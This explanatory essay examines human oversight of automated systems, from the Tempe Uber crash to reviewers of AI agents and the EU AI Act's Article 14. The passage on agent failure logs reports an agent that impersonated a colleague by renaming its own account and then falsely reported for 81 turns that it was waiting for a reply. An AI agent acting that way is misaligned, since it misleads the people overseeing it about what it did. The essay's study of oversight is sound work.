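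The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, had the car's sensor log, a video of the operator and her phone records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman about 350 feet ahead and classified her as a vehicle | |
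| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and expected her to stay still or move along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Saw a bicycle in its path and held back from braking for 1 second, without an alert | |
| 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | |
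| 0.02 | | Began to steer left |

The system's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. The company had built in the 1-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

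The operator could see both the output, which was the car's movement, and the reference, which was the road ahead. A tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but nothing stated how the car should respond to traffic, so she had to judge that from the road. For most of the last six seconds, the movement looked normal. The car held about 44 miles per hour in its lane, just under the speed limit, and then slowed slightly for a planned right turn at the next junction. Only someone who compared the car's movement with the road ahead could have seen that it was wrong.

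An attentive operator would probably have had time to do this. The NTSB estimates that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The lower figure is measured from the moment the car came out of a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact. It seems slightly too low, because the NTSB apparently subtracted the car's stopping time from the time to impact, and a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. With the NTSB's speed and braking figures, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, which leaves roughly 2.6 seconds.

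The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. In the last 3 minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and was on the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes before the crash.

A sound can alert someone who is not looking at the display. The car had a factory-fitted collision warning and emergency brake, but Uber kept both off while its own system was driving, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. By the same calculation as above, that would have left the operator about 1.4 seconds to look up and brake hard. The emergency brake alone would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of the woman's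 movement.

### Why she was not looking

The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and cites the laboratory work on reliable automation. This is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. However, her account began streaming the show a few minutes before the car reached a public road, before the automation had done anything that evening. She may have learned on earlier trips that she could look away safely, or she might have watched television in any dull job. A single case can't show which explanation is right.

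The company's records are also inconclusive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. But supervisors rarely watched the videos from the cars, usually only after someone had reported a problem, so the true number could be much higher. The company had never reprimanded the operator in the crash, who had earned a performance award a few months earlier.

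About five months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second person in each car. The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. When testing resumed in December 2018, the company put the second person back and installed a camera system that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking system on and limited the cars to 25 miles per hour. Because the company made these changes together, even a perfect safety record afterward would not show which of them had helped.

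### Drivers who supervise partial automation

Ordinary drivers do a similar job in cars with *Level 2* automation, which steers and adjusts the speed but needs constant supervision. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes of such cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. These drivers, too, had the road as a reference, but no explicit statement of what the car should do.

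The rate at which drivers fail to step in can't be estimated from two crashes alone. Two misses would mean that drivers stepped in 99.8 per cent of the time if they had needed to do so 1,000 times, but only half the time if they had needed to do so four times. The crash files would look the same in both cases. Estimating the rate would require a record of every time drivers needed to act, including the times they did.

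In *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski used a driving simulator to test two ways of keeping drivers involved. One system described each upcoming situation on a display in the driver's line of sight and indicated how the automation would behave, which gave drivers something explicit to compare the car's behaviour with. The other only warned drivers who had looked away for too long. Seven people drove for 15 minutes with each system while also doing small tasks on a tablet.

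| Share of time | With upcoming situations described | With warnings only |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road just before taking over | 77% | 58% |
| Looking off the road while the automation drove | 60% | 52% |
| Looking off the road while driving themselves | 27% | 40% |

Drivers seem to have used the descriptions to choose when to look. They watched the road more just before taking over but less while the automation was driving. This approach is efficient as long as the system announces every situation that matters. It would not have helped in Tempe, because the driving system had not detected that it was heading for a pedestrian.

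The evidence for these differences is weaker than the p-values below 0.001 suggest. Pradhan and colleagues appear to have treated many gaze samples and survey answers from the same seven people as independent. The two systems also had different rules for when to warn a driver, and the one with descriptions let drivers look away for longer. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that the warning rules may have affected the result.

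### AI agents at work

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) analysed developers' survey answers about 86 AI agents that were in regular use or on trial with real users. They also interviewed 20 development teams. For 60 agents, developers reported how many steps the agent ran before a person intervened. Of these, 68 per cent ran at most ten steps, and 47 per cent ran fewer than five.

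Pan and colleagues also report that 74 per cent of the agents depend primarily on human evaluation. Developers could select several methods, however, so the figure measures how many used human evaluation, not how many relied on it most. It is based on only 31 answers and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Fifty-two per cent used another AI model as a judge. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events. They answered between July and October 2025, so newer agents may run longer without a person.

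The survey does not establish whether reviewers had an explicit reference. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of test tasks with expected outputs. Their reviewers may still have had a patient's file or a company rule to check against, but in many cases the standard was probably the expert's own judgment. With coding agents, developers could instead compile the program and run tests. One team, whose agent prepared requests for insurance approval, learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

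A step limit determines when a person gets the chance to intervene, not whether she notices anything. It also affects how often she will find a fault. Suppose that each step has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a fault, independently of the others:

| Steps between reviews | Reviews per 1,000 steps | Reviews with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 18% |
| 50 | 20 | 64% |

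With a short limit, the reviewer has less to read each time and can stop a fault before the agent builds on it. But she does more reviews, and each is less likely to contain a fault. People tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so some of the benefit may be lost.

Some teams reduce the work by having an AI judge rate its confidence in each output. Experts then check the outputs with low ratings and a random sample of the rest. They need the random sample because the judge can give faulty outputs high ratings, but proving high reliability this way takes many hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of outputs are faulty, an expert has to check about 300 random outputs and find no faults. At 5 minutes each, this takes 25 hours. Showing that fewer than 0.1 per cent are faulty takes about 3,000 outputs and 250 hours. If the expert notices only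 80 per cent of faults, the outputs and hours needed rise by a quarter.

An agent's log may help a reviewer more than its final answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it.

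In one published run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer would have had to compare the instruction with the earlier steps to find the mistake.

The final answer can hide a crash. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written.

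These results don't show that a human reviewer would have caught the errors. An AI model did the annotation, and it had the information that each run had failed, which makes warning signs easier to recognise. Wang and colleagues also studied only failed runs. Successful runs may contain just as many observations that seem to contradict the agent, in which case a reviewer who stopped the agent at each one would raise many false alarms.

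### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. The article mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

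Article 14 does not explicitly require a display of what the output should have been. A provider could argue that an overseer can interpret an output correctly without one, although this is hard to believe when the output is a long program or summary.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

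### When oversight is only nominal

Critics doubt that requirements of this kind achieve much. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does. They distinguish an information loop, where a person is kept informed, like someone copied on messages, from a control loop, where her commands change what the system does. The phrase suggests control even when the person only receives information.

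Companies can benefit legally from this vagueness, because some protections in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, cover only decisions made entirely by machine. A company that adds a person who approves everything may therefore avoid these obligations without improving its decisions. Ben Green, whose 2022 paper Wilson and colleagues cite, argues that oversight rules also let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape responsibility for the harm.

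Wilson and colleagues support their case with a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Where the AI was better than the people, the two together performed worse than the AI alone.

Wilson and colleagues infer from this that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this doesn't follow. Suppose people are right 75 per cent of the time and an old AI system 70 per cent, and together they are right 78 per cent of the time. With a new system that is right 90 per cent of the time, they reach 85. The combination used to be more accurate than either people or the AI alone and is now less accurate than the AI alone, but its decisions have improved.

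Defenders of human oversight reply that it can work under the right conditions. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say that people need to understand how the system reaches its decisions, have enough time to act, and be able to change the result. For example, if a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must let her correct it and then use the correction. Wilson and colleagues end with similar questions about what people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening makes any difference. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence alone does not prove oversight. The two sides therefore largely agree on how to tell real oversight from nominal oversight.

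The Tempe crash suggests that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The operator could see the road and the car's behaviour, would probably have had enough time, and could have taken control at once by braking or steering. But the car had handled the route many times, and her employer rarely checked whether she was watching. The cars already had cameras that would have allowed such checks, and the NTSB points out that regular review of the videos could have revealed phone use.
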